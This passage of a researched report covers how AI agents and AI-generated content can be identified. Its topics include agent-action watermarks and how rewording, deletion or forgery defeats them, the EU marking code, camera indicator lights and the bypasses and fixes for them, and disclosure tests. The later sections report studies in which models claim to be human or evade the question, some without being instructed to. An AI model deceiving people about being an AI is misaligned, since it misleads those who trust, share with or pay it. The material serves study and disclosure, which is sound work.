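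These safeguards require observing a lot of behaviour. AgentMark's tests used a 128-bit identifier, and its agents carried about 4.9 bits per software task. At that rate, an identifier with 15 extra bits would take roughly 29 tasks to read, though a shorter one would need fewer. SeqWM's tool tasks had at most six steps each, and the paper's predicted score implies that its detector pooled at least 386 actions. A shopkeeper who answers one call sees far fewer actions than that.

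### Missing and altered records

A single missing action can ruin detection in Agent Guide. If the record lacks the fifth action, the detector compares the sixth with the marks for round five, and every later comparison is wrong too. When An and colleagues deleted random actions from the records, Agent Guide's detection collapsed at low deletion rates, while SeqWM's declined gradually as they deleted up to half of all actions. In SeqWM, with a window of three, each missing action can spoil at most four comparisons.

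AgentMark spreads its identifier over many steps, so the identifier can be recovered even if some steps are missing. The method is much less reliable when the verifier has only a reworded version of what the agent saw. In a test on 134 household tasks, the agent chose the same action in 49 per cent of steps after such rewording, and the detector recovered the right bits in only 17 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues found that AgentMark decoded every bit correctly with the probabilities recorded during the task, but only 11.6 to 70.5 per cent of bits with probabilities estimated afterwards.

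LoRo-Mark repeats its ownership message three times in 52 actions by default. Zou and colleagues recovered the message every time when they replaced 5 per cent of the actions, 88 per cent of the time when they replaced 10 per cent, and 34 per cent of the time when they replaced 20 per cent. Repeating the message seven times raised recovery at 20 per cent replacement to 91 per cent, but required 122 actions. With three copies, the first third of the record was enough to recover the message if the end was cut off, because it contains one whole copy.

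On telecom tasks, rewording damaged DASMark's watermark more than any other test, leaving 58 per cent of its bits correct. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so little of the mark was left. On sales tasks, 88 per cent of bits were still correct after rewording. Random word deletion and synonym substitution left between 78 and 86 per cent correct, depending on the task.

Even on intact records, DASMark recovers 94.8 per cent of bits correctly. If errors are independent, a 32-bit identifier comes out entirely correct only about 18 per cent of the time. A practical system would have to repeat the identifier or add error correction, and either would require more explanations, because each bit uses two.

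These tests mostly use random or generic changes. An and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both leave tests against attackers who adapt to the scheme for future work. Research on text watermarks gives some reason for concern. According to An and colleagues' review of it, outsiders have inferred enough about secret marking rules from published outputs to forge marks as well as remove them. A forged mark would make an innocent operator's agent appear responsible.

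### Who can read the marks

To check for an Agent Guide or SeqWM watermark, a verifier needs the secret key, the sequence of actions and the options the agent had at each step. A platform that logs everything an account does might have enough of this record to run the check if the operator shared the key. It could then tell the maintainer that a particular operator's agent probably controls the account. The maintainer sees only a code change and a few messages, and can learn nothing from either scheme without the platform's help.

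AgentMark also requires the probabilities from each step, which normally exist only in the operator's logs. A bystander would have to ask the operator to run the check and then trust the answer. The scheme is more useful to a court or regulator that can demand the logs. Even then, the check can identify an agent but not what it was told to do.

DASMark's detector doesn't need the probabilities or the original options, so in principle an operator could offer it to the public. But it works on the explanations an agent writes before using its tools, and the person dealing with the agent usually doesn't see those.

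LoRo-Mark gives bystanders no information, because the mark appears only when the owner sends an authenticated request. Zou and colleagues designed it this way so that the mark can't affect performance in ordinary use.

Access is limited because most of these schemes are meant to catch people who copy an agent's records. An and colleagues note that a single high-quality record of an agent solving a programming task can cost about $100 to produce, which makes copying attractive. The owner has good reason to keep the mark hard for copyists to notice, but a bystander needs a signal that anyone can find.

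Publishing the key wouldn't reconcile the two aims, because anyone who can use it to recognise marked choices can also use it to imitate or avoid them. Signed requests don't have this problem, since people can check signatures with the public key but can't create them with it. Instead of publishing the watermark key, an operator could keep it secret and run a service that checks records for the watermark. To check an agent's behaviour, people would have to send the service long logs of what the agent did, which might include other people's data.

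### What theory rules out

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably lowering the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can judge whether an output is still a good answer and can alter it with a reasonable chance of keeping it good. They also assume that such changes can reach enough of the range of good answers. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key and can use a weaker model than the one that produced the output.

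Part of the reason is that a detector that rarely flags human writing must treat almost all possible good texts as unmarked. So for any marked essay there are many unmarked essays of similar quality, and the assumptions guarantee that the attacker can reach one. The assumptions are less plausible when a task has only a few good answers, but the system then has little room to mark its output.

The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that withstand a specified, limited kind of damage. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents a text watermark that provably survives a fixed share of random substitutions and deletions. It protects better against accidental damage and careless copying than against a determined adversary, whose changes are not random.

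Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the proof's assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. Automated attacks of the kind in the proof removed text watermarks only 26 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent once human reviewers had discarded texts of poor quality. Software often misjudged whether a text was still good, and the attacks' edits took effect much more slowly than the theory assumes. Removing a watermark was therefore harder in practice than the proof suggests, although the results don't contradict the theorem. This difficulty may not last, because better models are likely to judge quality better.

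Both the theorem and the experiments concern removing an existing watermark, but an operator who wants to stay hidden can choose never to add one.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The watermarking schemes described so far depend mostly on software around the model, such as the program that picks the next token or action. Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses that software and may use a version that never adds a mark.

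A developer can try to build the mark into the weights instead. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a mark can be unremovable, under assumptions about what the attacker knows. In tests on two fairly small models, random changes to the weights reduced detection to 50 per cent only after making the text worthless. By contrast, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing built-in marks often didn't survive the ordinary adjustments that users make to open models, so users can remove a mark without meaning to.

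Developers also cannot recall released model weights. If researchers break a hosted service's watermark, the company can quickly switch to a better one, but copies of a published model keep the old watermark, or have none, for as long as people use them.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's approach to imperfect marks is to combine several. In June 2026 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate for showing compliance with Article 50. Providers that don't sign must convince the national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

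Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that, according to the code, no single technique currently meets all four of the AI Act's requirements for marks, which include resistance to deliberate attacks. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers will therefore usually need at least two machine-readable layers, typically digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The watermark may survive when the metadata is lost.

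Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a single layer of marking for it. The code requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which probably exempts many of the messages an agent sends to a shopkeeper or maintainer. In the simple scheme with γ = 0.5, a 200-token text needs 129 marked tokens to reach z = 4.

The code's marks are for audio, images, video and text, so they don't cover behaviour such as clicks and web requests. An ordinary telephone call also can't usefully carry two layers of marking, because it transmits sound without metadata. Only an audio watermark could reach the shopkeeper, who would have to record the call and find the right detector.

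Providers must offer a detector that is normally free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get unlimited free access.

Finding the right detector is a separate problem, because each one recognises only its own provider's marks. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says fact-checkers have to upload an image to one provider's system after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries through a common interface, put a readable pointer to the right detector in the content, share one detector, or use a comparable method.

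*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises the code's commitment as making marks non-removable to the best of the signatories' abilities, which falls short of promising permanence. Providers also agree to keep existing metadata marks, as far as is technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's content, and to use their terms and conditions to forbid users from stripping metadata. Those terms bind only the provider's customers, so they don't stop a stranger who finds the file online from removing the marks.

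About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small or recent companies. The updated list from the European Commission (2026) has 95 signatories to the section for providers and 192 to the section for deployers, with some organisations in both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the provider section. Some organisations that aren't known for developing AI have signed it too, including Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the total is a poor indicator of how much AI content will carry marks.

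*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies already working with Google on transparency tools, which include its SynthID watermark. Meta signed the code but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reported. That concern applies mainly to visible labels, since people don't see hidden watermarks.

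Companies that supply only models can also sign the provider section, although the legal duty falls on providers of complete systems. This could help with open-weight models, because a developer can build in a mark before others turn the model into products. Meta, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, which have all released open models, have signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models are widely used, don't appear on the list.

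## Security tests of camera indicator lights

Smart glasses raise a similar problem to openly released models, because the buyer has both the camera and the light meant to warn other people. Manufacturers try to link the two so that the camera can't record while the light is off. Security researchers have tested such links mostly on laptops, while much of the public evidence on glasses comes from owners who wanted to get rid of the light.

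### What switches the light on

| Arrangement | What switches the light on | What the person being filmed has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared power or signal | The same electricity or signal that starts the camera | The circuit, and that no software or owner has changed how it behaves |
| Internal software | A program inside the camera or the glasses | The maker's program, and that nobody else can replace it |
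| Operating system | The software that also runs the apps | Every program with enough privileges to control the camera or the screen |
| Isolated part of the chip | A small separate system that ordinary software can't reach | The chip's design and the company behind it |

With a shared connection, software doesn't control whether the light comes on. But if the lamp burns out, the camera may keep working unless something also checks that the lamp is lit.

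Firmware, the device's internal software, can make that check. It also lets the maker choose a blinking pattern or adjust the brightness after the sale. But firmware can contain mistakes, and somebody might replace it. Makers can reduce the risk of replacement by building devices that accept only updates with the maker's digital signature.

A light that depends on the operating system is the weakest of these, since malware that takes over the system may take over the light too. Some older webcams came with a setting for turning the light off, which malware can change as easily as the owner can.

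One fairly good argument for letting a camera record without a light is that anti-theft software can photograph whoever is using a stolen laptop, and a light would warn the thief. But the same software can photograph anyone who uses the laptop. Officials at a Pennsylvania school district obtained pictures of students through such software on school laptops.

### Tests on two older laptops

Brocker and Checkoway (2014), in *iSeeYou*, showed that an ordinary application without administrator rights could record from the built-in camera of some older MacBooks and iMacs while the camera's light stayed off. This was surprising because the camera and light had what Technical.ly, a technology news site, calls a "hardware interlock", a physical connection meant to keep the light on whenever the camera was on. Even people who spied through hacked webcams had told each other on internet forums that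 nobody could disable the light because it was part of the hardware.

Besides wiring the indicator light to the camera, the designer has to make sure that no software can interfere with the connection. A person sitting in front of the laptop can't tell whether the designer succeeded.

The two researchers reported the flaw to Apple in July 2013. Apple employees followed up several times but didn't tell them of any plan to fix it. The researchers published a protective add-on for the Mac's operating system, although they considered a hardware change the proper fix.

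The researchers were apparently not the first to find the flaw. *Researchers describe how to cause older Apple computers to video record* (Yirka, 2013) reports that the FBI had known how to achieve the same result for several years. If so, the capability existed outside the laboratory years before owners heard of it. The article doesn't establish how often the FBI or anyone else used it.

A decade later, *Lights Out* (2024), a talk at the security conference POC, described a similar result for the webcam in "a few classic ThinkPad laptops". Malicious software could turn the light off while the camera kept recording. The talk presented this as confirmation that people who put stickers over their webcams have good reason to worry.

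One successful demonstration of this kind is enough to disprove the claim that a particular camera model can't record in secret. It can't show how many people were filmed that way or whether other models have the same flaw. Brocker and Checkoway examined a single generation of cameras from one manufacturer.

### What Apple changed

Apple now states that a Mac's camera can't turn on without its indicator light. According to heise online's *MacBook Neo*, the MacBook Air and MacBook Pro use a hardware connection for the light. Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* recommends watching the light instead of fitting a camera cover, because a cover thicker than 0.1 millimetres might damage the display. Anyone can see that a cover blocks the lens, but checking Apple's claim about the light takes a specialist.

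iPhones and iPads show a green dot on the screen when the camera is on and an orange one for the microphone. Software alone controlled these dots at first. iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone* reports that the M4 iPad Pro was the first device on which a protected part of the chip displayed them.

The MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop with no lamp beside its camera, also uses an on-screen light. According to TidBITS's *What’s New in Apple’s Platform Security Guide*, an entry about this light was the only change in the guide's March 2026 edition. The entry, Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, says the design should prevent untrusted software from using the camera without showing the light, even if the software has "root or kernel privileges", the highest levels of control over a computer.

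Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) explains how the laptop's on-screen camera light works, based on a message from the developer Guilherme Rambo. The light runs in an "exclave", an isolated part of the chip with its own small operating system, which exchanges very little with the main one. The exclave draws the indicator dot directly on the screen hardware, so malware that controls the rest of the computer should be unable to paint over it. The blogger first assumed that a separate lamp was much safer, but then changed his mind. Rambo calls the on-screen light "almost as secure" as a hardware one and adds that it also shows when the microphone is on, which a camera lamp does not.

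Rambo doesn't explain the "almost". One plausible reason is that an exclave still runs a program, however small, and programs have faults.

These accounts describe how the light should work, not the results of attempts to defeat it. TidBITS argues that Apple could not hide a false security claim for long because researchers and criminals examine its products so closely. That is reasonable for a deliberate lie, but an honest mistake can stay secret if the people who find it want to exploit it. The FBI, for example, reportedly kept its knowledge of the older MacBook's light to itself for years.

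Apple's designs are also meant to protect a device's owner from malicious software. That suits a laptop, but it doesn't help most bystanders. When someone films a stranger with a phone's rear camera, the green dot faces the person filming. With smart glasses, the owner may be the attacker, and neither a shared wire nor an exclave prevents an owner from altering the hardware.

### Meta's light and the paid modification

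Meta's glasses have a white light on the front of the frame, facing the people being filmed. It blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. In its answers to common questions, Meta (2026) says that the light has no off switch and that the company tested different levels of brightness so that people could see it in daylight. Meta gives no figures from those tests, and passers-by may not notice the light even when it is lit. Only the wearer hears the shutter sound. Meta decided against a louder one because it considers it impractical to make a sound that carries far enough.

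Starting with the second generation, Meta's glasses also check whether something is blocking the light and, if so, disable the camera until the light is clear. This safeguard works only against the kind of interference that Meta anticipated.

In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* reported that customers around the United States were paying for a modification that disables the light. The modified glasses look new, and all their other functions still work. The light was therefore not tamper-resistant, nor was it tamper-evident to bystanders, because the modification left no visible damage. The existing safeguard responded only to a covered light, not to a disabled one.

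The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the case in its monitor of AI incidents. *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* classifies it as harm that has already happened because people are selling and using modified glasses. An AI system generated that assessment from news articles, and the entry does not identify anyone who was filmed. The entry is good evidence that a market for modified glasses existed, but weak evidence of what buyers did with them.

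### Two updates in seven weeks

Meta responded on 7 July 2026 by announcing that its second-generation glasses would disable the camera if they detected that someone had physically tampered with the light or destroyed it (PPC Land, 2026). The update was mandatory, and Quartz (2026) describes the shutdown as permanent, unlike the earlier shutdown for a covered light. Meta said that no other kind of camera had done this. It also threatened legal action against businesses that sell modifications to the light, including those that advertise outside its platforms.

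Permanently disabling the camera is about as strict as failing closed can be, and it may penalize honest owners. If the light breaks in a fall and the glasses can't distinguish an accident from tampering, the owner loses the camera too. Meta accepted the risk of angry customers and perhaps warranty claims to protect bystanders.

Meta's July statement says that covering the light disables the camera. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was still giving this assurance on 14 August. But the glasses checked for a covered light only when a recording began, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). On 27 August, Alex Himel, the Meta vice president in charge of the glasses, announced an update that also stops the camera if the light is covered during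 a recording. Before the update, a passer-by who relied on the July statement would have been wrong to treat a dark light as proof that nobody was filming.

*Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) describes the change in programmers' terms. The July version treated a working light as a precondition, which a program checks once before it starts. The August version treats it as an invariant, a condition that must stay true until the recording ends. Repeated checks use the glasses' limited battery power, and there may be a short delay between checks. Meta has not published how often the glasses check, how they detect interference, or whether all its models behave the same way, so outsiders can't work out exactly what the company now guarantees.

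Software checks need repeated fixes because each one looks for particular signs of interference at particular times. An owner can take as long as necessary to find one case that the designers missed. Himel expects to release more updates, which can at least fix glasses that Meta has already sold.

Kuo thinks the lasting solution is new hardware, because the glasses check themselves and the wearer can modify them. The article cites an Apple patent application published on 13 August 2026 as a more promising approach. In that design, a secure audio processor plays a sound when the device captures something, and a separate secure microphone confirms that the sound played. Kuo argues that such a check would not depend on the wearer's good faith.

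That seems too optimistic, because secure circuits mainly keep software out, and a wearer can also interfere with the hardware around them. Apple's application describes an idea, not a tested product. A sound would also be open to Meta's objection that people at a distance can't hear it.

### How common tampering is

By early September, Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of users' smart glasses after detecting tampering. The company estimated that people had tampered with less than 0.1% of all the glasses it had sold (Capelouto, 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*).

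This estimate is better evidence of how common tampering is than any laboratory demonstration could be, but it is probably too low. Meta can detect only the tampering its software recognises, and the August update showed that the software had been missing some. Successfully modified glasses may therefore look intact to Meta. First-generation glasses lack the cover check, and the July announcement didn't extend the new check to them. Meta also has an interest in a low number. A more reliable estimate would require someone independent of Meta to inspect a random sample of glasses in use.

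Even an accurate estimate of the share of glasses that have been tampered with wouldn't show how many people were secretly filmed. One wearer could film hundreds of strangers for social media, while another may pay for the modification and hardly use it.

Himel argues that only "a tiny minority" try to get around the light and that the effort they make shows the protections are working. Kuo disputes the second claim because some reported bypasses take little effort. The argument also can't account for bypasses that Meta doesn't detect, which may include the easiest ones.

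Hong describes a signal that doesn't depend on the light. Nearby Glasses, a free app with more than 100,000 downloads, alerts its users when Meta's glasses are close by. Its developer, Yves Jeanrenaud, calls it "an imperfect approach". The app can detect that glasses are present but not whether they are recording, and like a Remote ID app for drones, it helps only people who have installed it.

### When the camera senses without saving video

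In the same week as the July update, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses with a feature called "super sensing". According to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*, the glasses would take a picture every few seconds and capture sound continuously. An AI model would analyse both and send its analysis to Meta's servers as text. The wearer could later ask the assistant about things they had seen or heard, or get a reminder to buy ingredients while walking past a shop. The Information had earlier reported that Meta was also exploring facial recognition, which could supply the name of someone the wearer had met.

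Executives planned to leave the light off while the feature ran, although several people told the newspaper that this could change. Meta would not store the raw pictures and sound, and the wearer could not access them. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives a second reason for leaving the light off, "LED fatigue", presumably meaning that people would stop paying attention to a light that was on all day.

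Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes. It told reporters that it builds in privacy from the start and that people around the wearer must like the glasses too. It also pointed to its Aria research glasses, which it says can help people without taking photos and videos the way an ordinary camera does. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the anti-tampering update was a positive step but seemed at odds with the plan for the prototype. He added that a cynic might see the update as a distraction.

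Meta's July statement does not rule out such a plan. Meta said that the light blinks when the glasses capture content "for your gallery", the wearer's own collection of photos and videos, and Himel used nearly the same words in August. Pictures taken only for an AI model to analyse never reach the gallery. Keeping the light off during continuous sensing would therefore be consistent with what Meta has promised, though probably not with what most passers-by think the light means.

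In current practice, the light comes on in more situations than that promise covers. A Q&A sheet from the retailer Sunglass Hut says that the light stays on throughout a "live AI" session, in which the wearer talks to the assistant about their surroundings. Meta's rules for testing prototypes in public say that a light comes on while the cameras are in use. Both descriptions tie the light to camera use, whether or not the wearer can keep the pictures.

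The case for leaving the light off is strongest if bystanders mainly fear that a stranger will keep or publish a video of them, which can't happen if there is no video. If the light were always on, bystanders also couldn't tell when the wearer started an ordinary recording, unless recording had a clearly different light pattern that they had learned to recognize.

But the text an AI model wrote about the pictures can remain after the pictures are deleted. A line of text that records who met whom in which café takes up almost no space and is far easier to search than hours of video. If the glasses also recognised faces, they could identify a passer-by without keeping any images. The raw data might not be deleted either. Digital Trends' *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses* reports that Meta was considering using recorded data to train its AI models, which would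 require keeping at least some of it.

Sensing without a light would also rule out a lamp that shares its power with the camera, because such a lamp lights up whenever the camera runs, whatever happens to the pictures. The glasses would instead need software that distinguishes sensing from recording and keeps the lamp dark during sensing. Bystanders would have to trust that software, as well as Meta's account of what happens to the data. According to Digital Trends, Meta could add the feature to existing glasses through an update. The glasses would look the same, so a passer-by couldn't tell that a dark lamp no longer meant an inactive camera.

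## What deployed AI systems disclose

Anyone can test the recording light on smart glasses by buying a pair. It is harder to check what AI agents tell people, because an agent's behaviour depends on the conversation and on instructions that each customer can change. Researchers have read what companies publish about their agents, asked language models whether they are AI, and tested whether a website can recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

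### What companies document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers selected them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that the public can use without programming and that either attract a lot of interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the agents are chat applications, five operate a browser, a computer or a phone, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from websites, documentation, demonstrations and published papers.

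| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default disclosure to users or third parties | 21 |
| Stable User-Agent name and address ranges published | 7 |
| Chrome-like User-Agent name and home or local addresses | 6 |
| Support for watermarking generated media | 3 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

Sixteen agents had no clear public statement about how they access websites, including whether they obey robots.txt, the file site owners use to list what automated visitors should not access.

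As described earlier, a Chrome-like name isn't always a disguise, but the intention is clearer in some cases. Browser Use, an open-source agent, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that the rules for crawlers shouldn't apply to its assistant because it fetches pages for a user, as a human assistant would. That is a reasonable argument about access, but it doesn't justify hiding what the assistant is, since a human assistant who phones a shop for an employer can normally say so.

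The Index's summary states that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, but the evidence shows only that their makers don't document any such disclosure. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave. Their entries use "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. A company could have trained its agent to introduce itself as an AI without mentioning this on its website. The researchers also relied on English and Mandarin sources, so they may have missed policies in other languages.

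The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 per cent responded in any form, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The opportunity to respond makes the figure of 21 somewhat more credible, since a company whose agent does disclose itself could easily have said so. But most companies didn't respond at all, so their silence is only weak evidence that their agents don't disclose themselves.

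Documentation of disclosure would not prove much either, because nobody checked whether the agents behave as described. A tester could easily resolve many of these cases by having each agent email the tester and checking the message for disclosure.

The Index also leaves out some agents that bystanders are likely to meet. It excludes products built for one field, so a service that only makes sales calls would probably not qualify. An agent built by a hobbyist at home probably wouldn't either. Large companies have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them on the AI Act, so agents outside the Index may well disclose less than those in it.

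### Platforms that leave disclosure to their customers

Enterprise platforms generally make the business that deploys an agent responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI. HubSpot's Breeze is one such platform. A business creates an agent there by filling in templates, and can have changes in its customer database trigger the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes the agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model.

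This division of labour seems reasonable, because only the business knows whether its agent will summarise internal records or write to strangers. But the business may not know it has this duty, or may prefer not to fulfil it. The platform could reduce the problem by switching disclosure on by default, so that the business would have to choose to turn it off.

EU law requires the provider of an AI agent to design it to identify itself as AI, and it isn't clear that a contract passing this task to the customer satisfies the rule. But a business that offers the finished agent under its own name may also count as the provider. A shopkeeper who gets a call from such an agent, with no disclosure that it is AI, would have trouble working out which of the two companies to complain about.

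### What has changed since the count

The AI Agent Index website accepts corrections but still describes agents as they were at the end of 2025. The most important change since then is that the AI Act's disclosure rules began to apply in August 2026, so some of the 21 agents may now have a notice that the Index doesn't record.

The researchers' count of one signing agent covered only their 30 agents, so it left out Amazon's agent browser, which is a tool for developers. Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025) had announced a preview of signed requests for that browser two months before the cut-off date. Amazon also planned to issue separate keys to individual customers once the protocol was final. This would help someone trace a harmful agent, because a signature could then lead to the business that ran it as well as to Amazon.

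Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* now lists Amazon's browser as signing by default. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents so that they qualify for higher rate limits, and that Google began signing in June. Google's instructions, described earlier, limit signing to some of its agents' requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Manus, an agent Meta had bought, had joined OpenAI, Amazon and Browserbase as a partner in a commercial scheme for recognising authorised agents. Joining a scheme doesn't show how many of an agent's requests carry a signature, and several of these reports come from companies that sell related products.

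Adoption is still patchy. *FP-Agent*, whose measurements date from spring 2026, lists four agents that did not take part in Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI was therefore signing for one of its agents but not for Atlas. All the progress also concerns signals to websites. There is no comparable list of agents that have started to identify themselves to people.

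### Asking a model whether it is an AI

A person who suspects that a caller is a machine can ask. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied whether people can trust the answer. According to AISI, people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely, trust its advice too much or be easier to manipulate.

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested six text models in March 2026, two of them also by voice. They asked each model 20 differently worded questions about identity under 35 sets of background instructions and repeated every combination ten times, giving 7,000 test cases per model in text. The voice tests repeated these with six synthetic speaker voices, giving 42,000 per model.

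The background instructions fell into four groups. One group only described a helpful assistant. The other three gave the model a human persona with a name and age, told it to keep up that persona whatever happened, or told it to conceal that it was an AI. A second AI model sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions and disagreed with two of them.

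In the plain condition, most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. The exception was EVI, a model from the voice company Hume, which did so much less often. With a persona, most of the text models disclosed it less than 50 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them to hide it. When instructed to conceal that they were AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases.

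The researchers then tried adding a general rule that the model must disclose when asked. Disclosure stayed below 25 per cent when the other instructions still called for concealment. A provider can't expect such a rule to work when a customer's instructions contradict it.

Voice made no consistent difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the results for Hume's model went both ways.

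The study tested only English, and each test consisted of just one machine-generated question and one answer. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and newer models have replaced the rest.

### Newer models and real people's questions

In June 2026 the institute followed up with *RealityTest*, which covers 17 text models and six speech models and replaces the machine-generated questions with questions from people. The team asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next in a conversation to find out whether the other side was human. They gave 3,152 responses, some written and some spoken, in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin.

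Only 31 per cent of the responses asked directly whether the other side was an AI. Another 18 per cent asked about the other side's life or background, 11 per cent requested something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3 per cent tried a trick that works on AI systems. The largest group, 37 per cent, didn't probe for an AI. Some of these people ended the conversation or checked whether the company was genuine. People asked directly least often in conversations that resembled online dating, probably because the question would insult a real person.

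In a survey of 503 UK adults, 62.6 per cent said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. Few respondents mentioned fraud or impersonation, but victims who never became suspicious would have had nothing to report.

The main test used only the direct questions, since these most clearly call for an honest answer. The models had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about disclosure. Disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 per cent in text and from 10 to 57 per cent in speech. Across all the answers the team graded, the models clearly disclosed that they were AI in 45 per cent, were evasive in 20 per cent and claimed to be human in 35 per cent.

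Newer models did not consistently disclose more often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the older GPT-4o. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in 66 per cent, while the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 92 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed in only 31 per cent of cases in text. All of these companies have since released newer models, to which these figures may not apply.

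The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, accounting for 26 per cent of the variation in text and 37 per cent in speech, compared with 18 and 10 per cent for the model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40 per cent of the time when asked the least effective questions. Someone who gets an evasive answer might therefore do better by rewording the question, though the study didn't test asking twice.

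Models also disclosed less often in situations where people had more need to be told. They disclosed in 61 per cent of cases when they played an AI companion, whose user already knows it is an AI, but in only 17 per cent of text conversations that imitated online dating and 23 per cent of those that imitated financial scams. When a model contacted strangers on behalf of a business, which is close to the shopkeeper's situation, it disclosed in 22 to 29 per cent of cases.

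The team then varied the instructions for the three best text models and the three best speech models, this time only in English. The table compares the results with those of the earlier study.

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues: six text models | *RealityTest*: three best text and three best speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No persona or role | Nearly 100% for most | 75–91% |
| A persona or role | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
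| Keep up the persona or role | Lower | Lower |
| Conceal being an AI | Under 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

The last column shows the strongest models in the study, so the average model would presumably do worse. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90 per cent when it had no assigned role to below 5 per cent when it was told to conceal that it was an AI. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another.

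An AI system may hide that it is an AI even if its operator hasn't asked it to. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models on tasks in which they acted as agents. All eight obeyed instructions to hide that they were AI, and seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when doing so helped with the task. An operator who sets an ambitious sales target could therefore end up with an agent that claims to be human, and could truthfully say that nobody told it to.

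These tests examined models, not finished products. A telephone service can play a recorded notice before the model speaks, or run a filter that catches questions about identity. The results therefore show what to expect when a product relies on the model alone, which could well be common among small businesses that buy a ready-made voice service. They do not measure how often people on real calls get an honest answer.

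### Can the model itself guarantee an answer?

Gausen and colleagues argue that honesty about being an AI should be built into the model. A business can remove a label from its chat window, and a phone call can't display one. If the model itself always answered truthfully, the protection would apply in every product that used it. Their rule covers only questions about whether the speaker is an AI or a human. A model could still claim to be a tutor or a romantic partner, so people who enjoy role-play would lose very little.

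They considered a standard code phrase that would force any AI to reveal itself, but decided against it because everyone would have to know the phrase, speakers of other languages would probably benefit less, and people who wanted to disable the response would know what to target. They prefer training methods that developers already use to stop models from producing harmful content, supported by output filters.

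Their own results show that current models are far from that goal. Like watermarking, the proposal suits hosted models much better than openly released ones, which users can alter. The researchers acknowledge that it can't help people who never think to ask. They mention scams in which a caller uses a cloned voice to impersonate a kidnapped relative. A terrified parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice is synthetic, and if they did, the criminal's system would deny it.

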